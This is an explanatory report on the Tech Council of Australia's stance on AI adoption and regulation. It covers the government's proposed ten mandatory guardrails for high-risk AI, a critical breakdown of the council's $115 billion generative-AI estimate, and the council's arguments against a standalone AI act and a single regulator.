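# The Tech Council of Australia on AI adoption and regulation

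## What is the Tech Council of Australia, and what was the government proposing?

The Tech Council of Australia is the technology industry's peak body, the Australian term for an association that represents a whole industry to government. Since 2023 it has argued that Australia should adopt artificial intelligence quickly and accept some new rules for its riskier uses. It wants existing regulators to apply those rules, through existing laws where possible, and it opposes a single AI act for the whole economy. The council calls this approach risk-based, though others call it "light-touch".

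The federal government moved towards binding rules in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 it proposed ten legal duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. It asked the public which of three legal options should impose them, including the AI act that the council opposed.

### The council and its members

Alex McCauley, who ran the start-up association StartupAUS, began work on a new body in 2020. According to the Tech Council of Australia's *History of the TCA*, he had noticed that young companies outgrew StartupAUS and then did not join another association, while more and more policy depended on technology. The new body absorbed StartupAUS and launched in August 2021, almost certainly on 11 August. The payments company Tyro (2021), a founding member, announced the launch as that day's news on 11 August, and Technology Decisions' *Industry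 leaders join forces to launch Tech Council* (2021) carries the same date, although the council's own history gives 18 August.

The council launched with three goals: to have a million people in technology jobs by 2025, to make the sector worth $250 billion a year to the economy by 2030 (Australian dollars, here and throughout), and to make Australia the best place to start and grow a global company. The jobs goal later became 1.2 million by 2030, and the government adopted it as a national target. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister from 2022 to 2025, said in his *Statement on Kate Pounder* that Pounder, the council's first chief executive, had an "influential role" in that decision. So the government was already listening to the council before AI regulation became an active policy issue.

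The Tech Council of Australia's *About Us* lists its founding members, which included the Australian software companies Atlassian, Canva and Culture Amp, the venture capital firms Airtree, Blackbird and Square Peg, and the local arms of Microsoft, Google and Stripe. Ridd's *EventsAir joins the Tech Council of Australia* reports that the telecommunications company Telstra joined later, alongside Salesforce and Workday. The council had about 160 member companies in March 2023, according to its *Digital Platforms* (2023), and more than 170 in February 2026, according to its *Tech leaders see ‘real and immediate’ opportunity in AI* (2026). Microsoft and Google supply AI that other companies build into their products, so the council represents both sellers and buyers of the technology.

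The Tech Council is a peak body, a type of organisation generally funded by its members' subscriptions. Under the terms in the Tech Council of Australia's *Our Members*, applicants must have an active presence in Australia and support the council's policy priorities. Members can sit on policy subcommittees, contribute to submissions and vote on the council's positions. The council tries to keep at least half of its membership Australian, but counting members doesn't show how much influence a company the size of Google has compared with a start-up.

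Its board has included both executives and former politicians from the start. InnovationAus reported that two of the eight directors at the launch were former innovation ministers, one federal and one from Queensland. Robyn Denholm, who also chairs Tesla, was the founding chair. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of Atlassian, succeeded Denholm in late March 2025, according to the timetable in AuManufacturing's *Atlassian co-founder to take over from Robyn Denholm as Chair*. Farquhar won another three-year term as a director in February 2026.

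Three people have held the post of chief executive:

- Kate Pounder, a former managing director at the consultancy Accenture, led the council from its launch until early February 2024. iTnews' *The Tech Council of Australia CEO steps down* reported that Pounder resigned for family health reasons, and that Ryan Black, the head of public policy, would act in the role.
- Damian Kassabgi came from senior jobs at Afterpay, Uber and Google, with a start date of mid-June 2024 in iTnews' *Former Afterpay, Uber exec lands at the TCA*.
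- Kate Cornick, previously head of the Victorian government's start-up agency LaunchVic, took over in May 2026, as CSIRO's *Dr Kate Cornick* confirms.

Pounder was therefore in charge for the first federal consultation on AI, and Kassabgi for the 2024 proposals.

### Australian law on AI in 2023

Australia had no law written specifically for AI in 2023. It relied on technology-neutral law, which applies to conduct whatever technology is involved. For example, Australian consumer law forbids misleading conduct in trade. If an airline promises a customer a refund and does not give it, the airline is answerable whether the promise came from a clerk, a leaflet or a chatbot.

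On the day the government opened its consultation, Pounder said in the Tech Council of Australia's *Tech Council welcomes discussion on safe and responsible AI* that it was "a common misconception that AI in Australia is unregulated", and named privacy, anti-discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property and workplace safety law as already in force. Regulators were applying some of their existing powers. In September 2023 the medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, issued guidance that companies whose medical software contains a language model have to show where their training and test text came from and why it suits Australian patients. In the same month the online safety regulator registered an enforceable code that requires search engines to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-assisted results.

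*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the main document in the debate, includes both cases. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also explained why it thought existing law fell short. The chatbot case illustrates most of its reasons. Consumer law applies after the customer has lost money, and it bears more on the airline that uses the chatbot than on whoever trained the underlying model. Many older statutes also assume that a human made the disputed decision, and a person who suspects an AI system of unfair treatment may be unable to prove how it reached its result. These reasons are consistent with Pounder's earlier statement that the next step was to look for gaps in existing laws. The two sides then disagreed over how large the gaps were and what should fill them.

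### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The government released its discussion paper on 1 June 2023, according to Insurtech Australia's *Submission to Discussion Paper* (2023). Its interim response followed in January 2024. By then ministers had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm in high-risk settings. They also accepted that a vast number of uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, carry little risk and should go ahead largely unimpeded. They appointed a temporary expert group to advise on binding rules. On 5 September 2024 the department published the proposals paper and a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which companies could start using immediately.

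Husic presented the rules as a way to get more AI into use. In the announcement, which the science news service Scimex reproduced in *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, the minister said that Australians wanted protections in case AI went wrong and that wider use would depend on winning their trust. Some survey evidence supported the claim that Australians wanted protections. Nicole Gillespie, who studies trust in organisations at the University of Queensland, told Scimex that in a 2023 survey 70% of Australians thought AI regulation necessary and only a third thought existing safeguards sufficient. Survey answers about trust are weaker evidence of what people would adopt. The announcement also cited the Tech Council's estimate that generative AI, which produces text and images, could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030.

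The public had four weeks to respond. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, objected that such a short period "disadvantages civil society and favours well-funded tech companies". The council's timetable supports his point, at least on speed. According to the *TCA Summary* it sent members, staff would hold briefings on 6 and 9 September and reconvene its data and AI working group on 10 September, five days after publication.

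### What counts as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed to define high-risk AI by principles. An organisation would have to consider the intended and foreseeable uses of its system and ask whether they could harm:

- a person's rights under Australian or international human rights law
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, reputation or something of similar weight, such as access to housing or finance
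- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law as a whole

It would then weigh how severe and how widespread the harm might be, including how likely it was and how well any precautions worked.

The department gave examples to show which uses of AI are high-risk. Software that scans CVs and determines whether an applicant is suitable is high-risk because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. An automated rostering system might be high-risk if, for instance, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance records probably is not high-risk, and face recognition that unlocks a personal phone need not be.

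The European Union and Canada had instead written lists of high-risk uses, and the department asked whether Australia should do the same. With a list, a company can work out more quickly whether its tool counts as high-risk, but harmless tools can be caught because they fall in a listed field. Principles avoid that problem but require judgement, and the Tech Council said in a note to members that it was unclear whether companies would assess themselves or someone else would decide.

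A test based on foreseeable uses also works badly for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, because people can adapt them to many tasks the developer never planned. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all such models, whatever their use. But in its consultation questions it also asked whether the guardrails should cover them all, and whether high risk would be better identified by advice from a scientific panel or by the amount of computation used in training, with possible thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. The choice matters because covering every model would include small ones as well as the largest. The European Union had chosen a middle course, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

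### The ten guardrails

The duties would fall on developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI, and on deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. One company can be both. In plain words, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted them to:

1. Publish an accountability process that sets out who is responsible for what and how the organisation will comply.
2. Identify the risks of a system before anyone uses it, reduce them, and keep watching for new ones.
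3. Protect the system and manage its data: know where the data came from, obtain it legally, and check that it fits the purpose.
4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure a qualified person can understand the system, intervene, and reverse a decision if necessary.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and make best efforts to ensure that AI-generated content is detectable.
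7. Give people whom the system affects a way to complain and to challenge the outcome.
8. Share information along the supply chain, so that deployers learn a system's limits and developers hear about its failures.
9. Keep records from which an outsider could check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation has met the guardrails, before the system goes on the market, and repeat it periodically and after any significant change.

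Developers of general-purpose models would also have to test them for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

Much of this follows the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill then before parliament. The first nine items are also almost the same as those in the voluntary standard. The tenth is the conformity assessment, whereas the tenth in the voluntary standard is for companies to consult the people their systems affect. The burden of the assessment would depend on who did it, and the department left open whether that would be the developer, an independent third party or a regulator.

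### Three ways to make them law

The department did not apply the legal options to its CV scanner example, but its descriptions of them make it fairly easy to see how the options would differ. Suppose an overseas company builds the scanner and an Australian retailer uses it to rank job applicants.

The government could amend existing laws one at a time. For the scanner, that would probably mean changes to discrimination, workplace and privacy law, each with its own schedule and regulator. The retailer would be dealing with laws it already knows, which the department counted as an advantage. But a regulator can require checks before sale only if its own legislation allows for them, as medicines law does. Hiring software has no such regime, so the overseas developer might never have to test anything, and the applicants would depend on the retailer's duties.

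Framework legislation would define high-risk AI and set out the ten guardrails in one statute, which existing regulators would then apply through amended laws. The retailer, a bank and a hospital would all work from the same definition. The statute alone would impose no obligations. The guardrails would apply to the scanner only after Parliament amended an existing law, such as discrimination law, to refer to them. The regulator for that law would then enforce them with its existing powers and penalties. If those powers do not extend to an overseas developer, the gap would remain.

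A standalone AI act would impose the duties directly. The developer would have to test the scanner and complete a conformity assessment before selling it to any Australian employer, and the retailer would have to tell applicants about it and handle their complaints. An AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce these duties. The act could exempt AI that another law already regulated adequately, such as software in medical devices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources warned that an act could duplicate obligations and make it harder for regulators to coordinate, and that a regulator would need time and money.

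The department officially had no preferred option, but its analysis was not quite neutral. It expected that amending laws one by one would worsen existing gaps and inconsistencies, but thought good drafting could deal with an AI act's duplication and coordination problems.

The Tech Council, by contrast, had already opposed a standalone act and a single AI regulator in its 2023 submission, as InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act* reported. In September 2024 it welcomed the proposals paper and its risk-based approach, and told members that it supported options that "leverage the expertise of well-established regulators". That wording fits both amending existing laws and introducing framework legislation, and the council did not choose between them at that stage.

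## Where does the figure of $115 billion a year come from, and what does it show?

The Tech Council's case for rapid adoption relies heavily on an estimate it made with Microsoft, one of its members. *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia, 2023) estimates that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, or 2% to 5% of its size. The amounts are in 2023 dollars and measure gross value added, which is the value of what industries produce minus the inputs they buy. Summed over all industries, that is close to GDP.

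The council sent the full report to a New South Wales parliamentary committee after Abigail Boyd asked about the research at a hearing. In the covering letter, the council's policy manager, Erika Ly, confirmed that the work "was not peer reviewed". The last nine pages of the report describe the method in enough detail for a reader to follow each step, but not to rerun the whole calculation.

### Sorting the tasks

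The modellers started with O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation and the time workers spend on them, and applied it to the Australian workforce. They set aside tasks that involve no language, code or mathematics, such as moving equipment, which make up about 30% of working hours. Then they checked whether each remaining task had any of these features:

- it requires dealing with another person
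- it is not routine or not well defined
- law, ethics or social convention requires a human to be involved

If a task, such as reconciling financial data, had none of them, the modellers assumed AI could automate it. If it had one, they assumed AI could assist the worker, for example in explaining a regulation. If it had two or more, they assumed no benefit. They estimated that AI could automate 22% of task-hours, assist with another 22% and make no difference to 26%. The shares vary a lot by job. The modellers classed 36% of an accountant's tasks as automatable, but only 5% of a nurse's.

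People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, each scored every task, and the modellers combined the two sets of scores. They gave GPT-4 a few example classifications and had people review a random sample of its answers, but published no error rate. The two 22% shares are therefore judgements about what a language model should be able to do, and nobody had measured them in workplaces.

### From freed hours to dollars

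Automation adds to output only if workers do something useful with the time it frees. The modellers assumed that the more of a job AI can take over, the smaller the share of freed time that goes to other work. They set that share at zero for telemarketers, who had the highest proportion of automatable hours (68%), and at 100% for caretakers, who had none. A curve between those two points gave an average of 93% across the economy. Microsoft and the Tech Council described this as a conservative assumption and not a forecast of employment.

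For each occupation, the gain in output per hour is then:

xt / (1 − x(1 − t))

Here x is the share of hours that AI automates, and t is the share of those hours that the worker spends on other tasks. If a worker has 100 hours of work, x is 0.1 and t is 0.9, then AI does ten of the hours, the worker spends nine of those on other tasks, and one is no longer worked. The gain is the nine hours of extra output divided by the 99 hours still worked, or about 9%. The modellers multiplied each occupation's gain by its value added per worker and by the number of workers they expected in 2030, then added up the results.

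The estimate assumes that an hour of AI-assisted work would be worth an extra 20% of the median wage, which is converted into value added using past ratios. The 20% comes from a 2016 study by the consultancy AlphaBeta, now part of Accenture, which found that complex work paid 20% more than work that machines could do. That pay gap between two kinds of work is weak evidence of how much better people do complex tasks with help from AI. Up to $25 billion of the total depends on the 20% figure.

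The smallest component is new products. The modellers expected the world market for generative AI software to reach about $220 billion in 2030 and assumed Australia would get 2.3% of it, matching its share of the world's billion-dollar technology start-ups. That makes about $5 billion in sales. Their middle scenario also puts the value added at about $5 billion, although value added is normally smaller than sales. Rounding or a currency conversion might explain this, and any error would have little effect on the total.

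### Why the range is so wide

The gap between $45 billion and $115 billion comes from adoption rather than from any of these steps. The modellers defined adoption as the share of suitable task-hours in which businesses actually use AI. They counted AI built into a company's processes, but not employees' occasional use of personal ChatGPT accounts.

The projection of adoption uses an S-shaped curve, fitted to the history of internet use in Australia, that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens. It uses three alternative assumptions about where generative AI stood on that curve at the end of 2023.

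| Scenario | AI in 2023 is like the internet in | Adoption in 2030 | Productivity ($bn) | Quality ($bn) | New products ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1987 | 13% | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Medium | 1990 | 21% | 55 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Fast | 1993 | 33% | 80 | 25 | 10 | 115 |

Each percentage point of adoption is worth about $3.5 billion a year in all three rows. The scenarios differ only in the midpoint of the curve, which moves by three years at a time. Anyone who quotes $115 billion is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that businesses will use AI for a third of the suitable work by 2030.

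### What the total leaves out

Regulation is not a variable in any of the equations. Microsoft and the Tech Council wrote that the real gains would depend partly on how Australia regulates the technology, and they listed responsible management of AI, including rules on transparency and accountability, among the conditions for achieving any of the three totals. But they did not estimate how a rule would change adoption. A new legal duty could slow adoption by adding costs, or speed it up by making customers and managers less nervous. The model can't be used to predict whether a given law would lower adoption, but if one did lower it by one point in 2030, the modelled loss would be about $3.5 billion a year.

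The modellers also deducted nothing for the costs of adoption, such as software subscriptions, connecting AI to older systems and retraining staff. They should have deducted subscriptions because the report measures gross value added, which excludes the inputs a business buys. They didn't subtract harms either, such as privacy breaches or bad advice to customers.

The modellers also assumed that AI in 2030 would be no more capable than it was in 2023, and they left out models that produce images, which probably makes the total too low. AI systems in 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 could, so the share of work they could automate or assist is likely to be well above 44%. It is hard to know whether this outweighs the missing costs.

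As a check, the modellers adapted a method by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Martin Baily and Anton Korinek that estimates the effect on productivity growth directly. It gave $85 billion for the medium scenario, compared with the modellers' own estimate of $75 billion. This offers some reassurance about the general size of the estimate, but both results assume medium adoption, so the comparison does little to test the assumption about adoption, which matters most.

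### How a range became one number

On the day of the launch, the headline of Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030* already left out the two lower scenarios, although the text gave all three. InnovationAus was more careful and tied the $115 billion to "fast adoption" in its opening sentence.

The government's September 2024 announcement of the mandatory guardrails, as reproduced by Scimex, kept the full range. The next sentence begins "That's why" and describes the appointment of the expert group, so ministers were using the industry's estimate to argue for regulation. The model is equally compatible with arguments for and against regulation.

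In July 2025, OpenAI used the number in *AI in Australia* (2025), a set of policy proposals for the country. It credited Microsoft and the Tech Council in a footnote and under a chart. But it dropped the two lower scenarios, replaced "generative AI" with "AI", and wrote that AI "is forecast to contribute" the full $115 billion. The 2023 modellers had asked readers to treat their adoption projections as a guide "rather than a definitive forecast". After that, the number's origin was easy to miss, and Saarinen's *OpenAI predicts AI could provide $115b boost for Australia* (2025) reported it as OpenAI's own projection.

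Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems and the figure's best-known critic, attacked it in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). Gal called the supporting evidence thin and argued that OpenAI had ignored failed projects, job losses and the concentration of wealth. Gal's main objection was to the speed of the predicted gains. Gal wrote that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for less than 5% of working hours, and that the gain in labour productivity was below 1%. Computers and the internet had taken decades to change the economy.

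This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's version, which gave no hint that adoption might be slow. It is a weaker criticism of the original, because the modellers based their adoption rates on the internet's slow spread, and even their fast scenario puts use well below half in 2030. But Gal's point about costs and harms applies equally to the 2023 report.

OpenAI has since paid for its own estimate, which Information Age reported in *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia* (2025). The estimate is up to $142 billion a year by 2030, of which $112 billion would come from wider use of AI and the rest from a domestic AI industry and exports.

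### The Productivity Commission's estimate

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research agency, reached almost the same amount by a different method. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) gives what the commission called a "back of the envelope" estimate that AI would add about $116 billion to GDP over the next decade. That is 4.3% of a $2.67 trillion economy, so it is best read as how much higher yearly GDP would be after the decade's gains.

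The commission multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the gain in that activity:

- **Share affected:** AI could help with 20% of tasks, and using it would be profitable for 70% of those. The 70% is halfway between 50% for custom-built systems and 90% for ready-made ones. This gives 14%.
- **Gain:** AI saves 21.5% of the labour on a task. In half of cases it saves only labour, which earns 53% of national income, so the gain is 11.4%. In the other half it saves equipment and office space as well, and the gain is the full 21.5%. The average is 16.4%.

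Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% rise in multifactor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Dividing the 2.3% by labour's 53% share of income gives the 4.3%.

The match with $115 billion is mostly a coincidence, because the commission estimated the effect of all AI over ten years, while the council estimated the effect of generative AI alone in 2030. But their assumptions are closer than this suggests. In the council's fast scenario, businesses use AI for 33% of the 44% of working hours that suit it, or 14.5% of all working hours. The commission's figure is 14% of tasks. The council's best case for 2030 therefore resembles what the commission thought likely by the mid-2030s.

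The commission also took some account of costs, since it counted only the tasks where AI would pay for itself. Based on its numbers, subscriptions, at least, seem to be a minor omission from the 2023 report. A chatbot costs a business around $40 a month per worker, while each 1% rise in productivity is worth about $150 a month.

The Productivity Commission's result is still very sensitive to the inputs. The commission started from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose more cautious assumptions give a multifactor productivity gain of only about 0.5%, or $26 billion in GDP. Estimates in other studies go as high as 13%. The commission also acknowledged that it could not estimate the effect of AI reforms directly, so its $116 billion figure can't be used to measure the cost of regulation either.

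### Adoption and productivity by late 2026

In 2026, about two thirds of Australian businesses reported some use of AI, but fewer than 10% reported significant adoption, according to Treasury advice to the treasurer cited in Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren't seeing productivity gains*. Adoption may have stopped growing among small and medium firms. In *Embracing AI*, a survey by NAB, one of the big four banks, 42% of them were using AI at the end of 2025 and 40% in early 2026.

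Counts of businesses don't measure the share of task-hours in the council's model, but the modellers did offer a rough test: the fast scenario would suit best if ordinary businesses, and not just pioneers, were already taking up generative AI by the end of 2023. Almost two years later, firms told the Reserve Bank that enterprise-level adoption was still at a very early stage, as AAP's *The roles expected to be in hot demand from AI boom* reported. Traced back from 2030 to 2026, the adoption curves for the three scenarios imply that about 6%, 11% and 18% of suitable hours would use the technology. The highest figure is also hard to reconcile with Treasury's advice, unless a few very large employers account for most of the use. On adoption alone, $115 billion looks like the least likely of the three results, although better models could make each hour of use worth more than the modellers assumed.

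The gains have barely appeared in national statistics. In a November 2026 speech, described in Robson's *How to use the RBA's predictions to get ahead of the curve*, Reserve Bank assistant governor Sarah Hunter said there was limited evidence so far of AI raising productivity across the economy. She compared AI with electricity, whose largest benefits took decades to arrive. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), about 82% of businesses reported that AI had no effect on their vacancies, 4% reported a reduction and less than 1% an increase. That would fit the assumption that workers mostly move on to other tasks, but it could also mean that businesses have hardly changed how they work.

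One finding in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) gives some support to the council's argument about regulation. Medium and large firms surveyed for the paper named regulation and access to suitable workers as the main barriers to raising their productivity in recent years. But they were referring to regulation in general, and Australia had no AI act at the time.

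### The council's own surveys

The council has also used surveys to argue that Australians are ready for AI. In August 2025 it published *Future Ready* with the technology companies Datacom and Salesforce and the investment firm King River. The research company Qualtrics surveyed more than 2,500 workers for the report. According to Ta Nea's *New report shows Australians embracing AI in the workplace* (2025), 93% of workers expected AI to augment jobs rather than replace them, and 84% of office workers said they used it at work.

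The sample was large and, by the council's account, representative, but the 84% covers only office workers. For comparison, almost half of all adults had used generative AI by July 2026, according to the Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), which reports on a study done with Google. The 93% is a prediction by workers about jobs and does not show how many people have lost or will lose work.

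Another result was that 49% of workers did not think government officials understood technology well enough to regulate it effectively. Damian Kassabgi, then the council's chief executive, argued from this that Australia needed flexible, risk-based rules that work with those of other countries. But a worker who doubts officials' expertise might equally want a specialist AI regulator, which the council opposes. Workers' main concerns about new technology were privacy, training and having a say in decisions.

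The Tech Leaders Survey of February 2026, which the council ran with Datacom, is much smaller, covering 108 founders and executives, 82% of them directors, vice-presidents or more senior. Datacom's *The 2026 Tech Leaders Survey at a glance* (2026) describes it as a "directional snapshot" of those who took part. AI was the defining trend of the year for 78%, up from 67% in 2025, and 90% thought Australia was doing too little about productivity and other economic problems. Only 7%, or about eight people, believed to a "great extent" that the country had the skills and infrastructure to meet future demand for AI. Even if the council had picked its respondents at random, results near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. People who run technology companies also have an interest in more spending on technology.

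## What rules did the council ask for, and why did it oppose a single AI act?

The Tech Council took part in four consultations on AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, and its position hardly changed. It opposed a standalone AI act, a single AI regulator and blanket bans, and it wanted a body of experts to help existing regulators. It supported its position with plenty of legal argument but very little data.

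### Four submissions

In 2023 the council told the federal government that new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary, as InnovationAus reported. It wanted regulators to focus on higher-risk uses, such as facial recognition and government services that deal directly with the public, and to avoid "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria". It proposed a temporary or ongoing group of technical, legal, academic and industry experts instead of an AI regulator. The group would help existing regulators learn about AI and advise them on how their laws apply to it.

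Kate Pounder, then the council's chief executive, said in Digital Nation's *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation* that she expected to find gaps in existing law where AI had created uses that lawmakers had not foreseen. She called privacy reform "key" because Australia had not properly updated its Privacy Act in years and AI depends on sound data.

The council gave a fuller account of its reasoning to a New South Wales parliamentary committee in October 2023. In the Tech Council of Australia's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), it repeated that AI was already regulated, but it also admitted several gaps:

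- Regulators had not made clear how existing laws apply to AI or how they would enforce them.
- The law did not settle who is responsible when several companies supply, adapt and use the same system.
- Australia had no way to coordinate AI policy, which risked "disjointed, incoherent or even inconsistent requirements".
- Privacy and copyright law had fallen behind international norms.

An appendix lists practices that careful companies already follow. They assess risks before and after release, bring in outside auditors, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, document their models and record where training data came from. Most of these practices reappear in the ten guardrails the government proposed eleven months later. By then the council and the government disagreed more about which law should require such practices than about the practices themselves.

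The third consultation was a Senate inquiry into adopting AI. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists a submission from the council and its written answers to questions from a hearing on 21 May 2024. The committee relied on those answers to summarise Singapore's draft framework for generative AI, which is guidance for companies, not a statute. The committee's findings appeared in Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* in November 2024, after the council had made its fourth submission, on the mandatory guardrails.

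### The council's response to the guardrails

In October 2024 the council rejected a standalone act, the third of the government's legal options, and a single regulator, according to *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024), a *Sydney Morning Herald* report that quotes its submission. Swan does not report the council choosing between the other two options, amending existing laws and passing framework legislation. The council had also left that choice open in its September note to members.

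The council's earlier concern about inconsistent requirements is a reason to prefer framework legislation, because all regulators would then work from one definition of high risk and one set of duties. But in 2023 it also warned against adding technology-specific rules on top of technology-neutral law, and framework legislation would do some of that.

The council was more specific about the definition of high-risk AI. According to the Parliament of Australia report, it supported general principles with a non-exhaustive list of examples, as did the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession. The committee recommended the same approach because it thought a list alone could miss dangerous uses and principles alone could leave companies uncertain. The combination removes only part of that uncertainty, because a company whose product is not on the list still has to apply the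 principles. The council's September question about whether companies would assess themselves therefore remains relevant.

Neither Swan nor the committee says whether the council wanted the guardrails to cover every general-purpose model. Some large developers opposed this, partly because they thought compliance would be burdensome. The committee did not name them in that passage, but Google, a council member, was among the companies that appeared before it. The committee replied that firms that can afford to develop such models can afford to comply, and it recommended adding general-purpose models to the list of high-risk uses. This reply is convincing for Google or Meta, but less so for a small Australian company that adapts someone else's model. The government's proposal would treat that company as a developer too.

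The council asked for clarity on how to divide responsibility between AI developers and deployers, but did not propose a division. It told New South Wales that one company can build a system for a good purpose and another can deploy it irresponsibly. In a September 2024 note, it again raised questions about compliance for organisations that use AI models in high-risk settings. Its members include both developers and deployers, so any detailed division would probably have burdened some of them more than others.

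### Existing laws

The council mainly argued that existing laws already cover most of the harms. It added company directors' duties to the statutes that Pounder had listed in June 2023. It also compared AI with manufacturing. Factories make thousands of different products, and Australia has no manufacturing act. The medicines regulator oversees medical products and food authorities oversee food, because the risks depend on the product.

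The council had some support from outside the industry. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the Senate inquiry that discrimination law already covers advances in technology. She wanted the government to adapt existing laws where it could, then regulate the specific gaps AI had opened.

The best reply to the council is the government's conclusion, in its January 2024 interim response, that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". The statutes the council listed may give an injured person a claim, but the list does not show that anyone had to test the system first. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) also accepts that current law may not adequately remedy some harms after they occur.

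The manufacturing comparison also supports the case for framework legislation. The council noted that the ACCC, the national competition and consumer regulator, oversees product safety, so manufacturing has a general layer of law beneath its specialist regulators. Framework legislation would add a similar layer for AI.

The gaps the council admitted also weaken its argument. Regulators could deal with the first gap by explaining existing duties in guidance, but they cannot use guidance to give an overseas developer a duty that Parliament has not enacted.

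### Duplication

The council also argued that a single act would be "counterproductive", because new AI rules on top of existing ones would add complexity and confusion. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry gave the Senate committee an example from Europe, where the AI Act and the general privacy regulation both govern systems that use personal data. The chamber feared that the overlap would duplicate requirements. SBS, a public broadcaster, also thought Australia could avoid duplication by relying on its existing frameworks.

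The committee accepted that an act could create unwanted duplication but thought careful implementation could limit it. It was more worried that amending each law separately could leave some rights unprotected, and that Parliament might have to revise many statutes every time the technology changed. In its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, ACCAN, which represents consumers of communications services, supported economy-wide rules as a default baseline for government and business.

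The amount of duplication would depend on the industry. A bank or a maker of medical software already answers to a specialist regulator and could well have to report the same risk twice. A company selling a CV scanner faces no comparable pre-sale check that an act would duplicate. The council's argument is therefore a good reason to exempt regulated industries, but a weaker reason to have no act.

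### A new regulator

The council told the government in 2024 that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly". It also predicted that expertise would collect in one agency while others lost staff or stopped building their own skills. A workplace regulator, for instance, might refer every question about hiring software to the AI regulator instead of learning to answer such questions itself. Neither the quotations in Swan nor the council's 2023 submission to New South Wales includes a cost estimate or an example of agencies elsewhere losing expertise this way.

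The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), had a similar concern. In its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, it broadly supported the guardrails but was wary of a new AI-specific regulator. Its view carries some weight because it already does this work, although as an established regulator it also has an interest in keeping its powers and budget.

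Supporters of a new body thought AI needed a regulator with a view of the whole economy. The *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) by Per Capita, a progressive think tank, recommends an AI Commissioner for this purpose. The Kingston AI Group, whose submission the Senate committee quoted, proposed a central audit body for the public and private sectors that could adapt faster than fixed legal requirements.

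The expert group proposed by the council would also bring scarce specialists together, to advise other regulators rather than replace them. The government had already tried something similar with a temporary expert group, and the 2024–25 budget included plans for a permanent advisory body. But advisers cannot investigate or fine companies, so the arrangement works only if existing regulators have sufficient powers.

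The government could have an existing regulator enforce an AI act, so the council's objections to a new agency do not apply to every version of such an act.

In 2023 the council cited Britain as a country that supported its existing regulators with expert advice and coordination. By October 2024 Britain was a less helpful example, because its new government had announced plans for an AI bill in July.

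### Investment

The council's warning about investment had the least evidence behind it. In both 2023 submissions, it warned in almost the same words that more AI regulation, combined with stricter rules in areas such as copyright, would risk driving capability and investment away ("offshore" in the federal submission, "out of the state" in the New South Wales one). The council gave New South Wales no example of a company that had left a country because of its AI rules. It said that Australia attracted only 0.3% of global venture capital, based on data from 2017 to 2021, but Australia had no AI act in those years, so something else must explain the low share.

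The argument is more persuasive when it concerns compatibility with other countries' rules. The council pointed out that Australia's home market is small, so its technology companies have to sell abroad to grow. If Australian rules differ from those overseas, a start-up has to pay for compliance twice. The Australian Institute of Company Directors made a related point when it told the Senate inquiry that the Productivity Commission had advised against rules inconsistent with, or stricter than, those of other countries.

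The committee argued for an economy-wide act on the grounds that it would be compatible with the approaches, or intended approaches, of the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States. The EU's act had commenced in August 2024, but Canada's bill was still before parliament in September and Britain had not yet introduced one.

An Australian company that sells high-risk AI in Europe already has to follow the EU's act, so a similar law at home would add little to its costs. But for a company that sells only in Australia, most of the compliance costs would be new. The argument for compatibility is therefore mainly about what the rules require, and a series of amended laws could differ from overseas practice as much as a single act could.

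In a footnote to its New South Wales submission, the council counted the EU's AI Act among the risk-based approaches, so its preference for "risk-based" regulation does not by itself rule out a single AI act.

### Who supported which option

The government received 300 submissions on the guardrails and prepared to publish 256 of them in October 2024. Ed Husic said support for action on high-risk AI was overwhelming, but people disagreed about how to go about it. Swan found that human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions favoured an act, while Atlassian and the big four banks opposed it.

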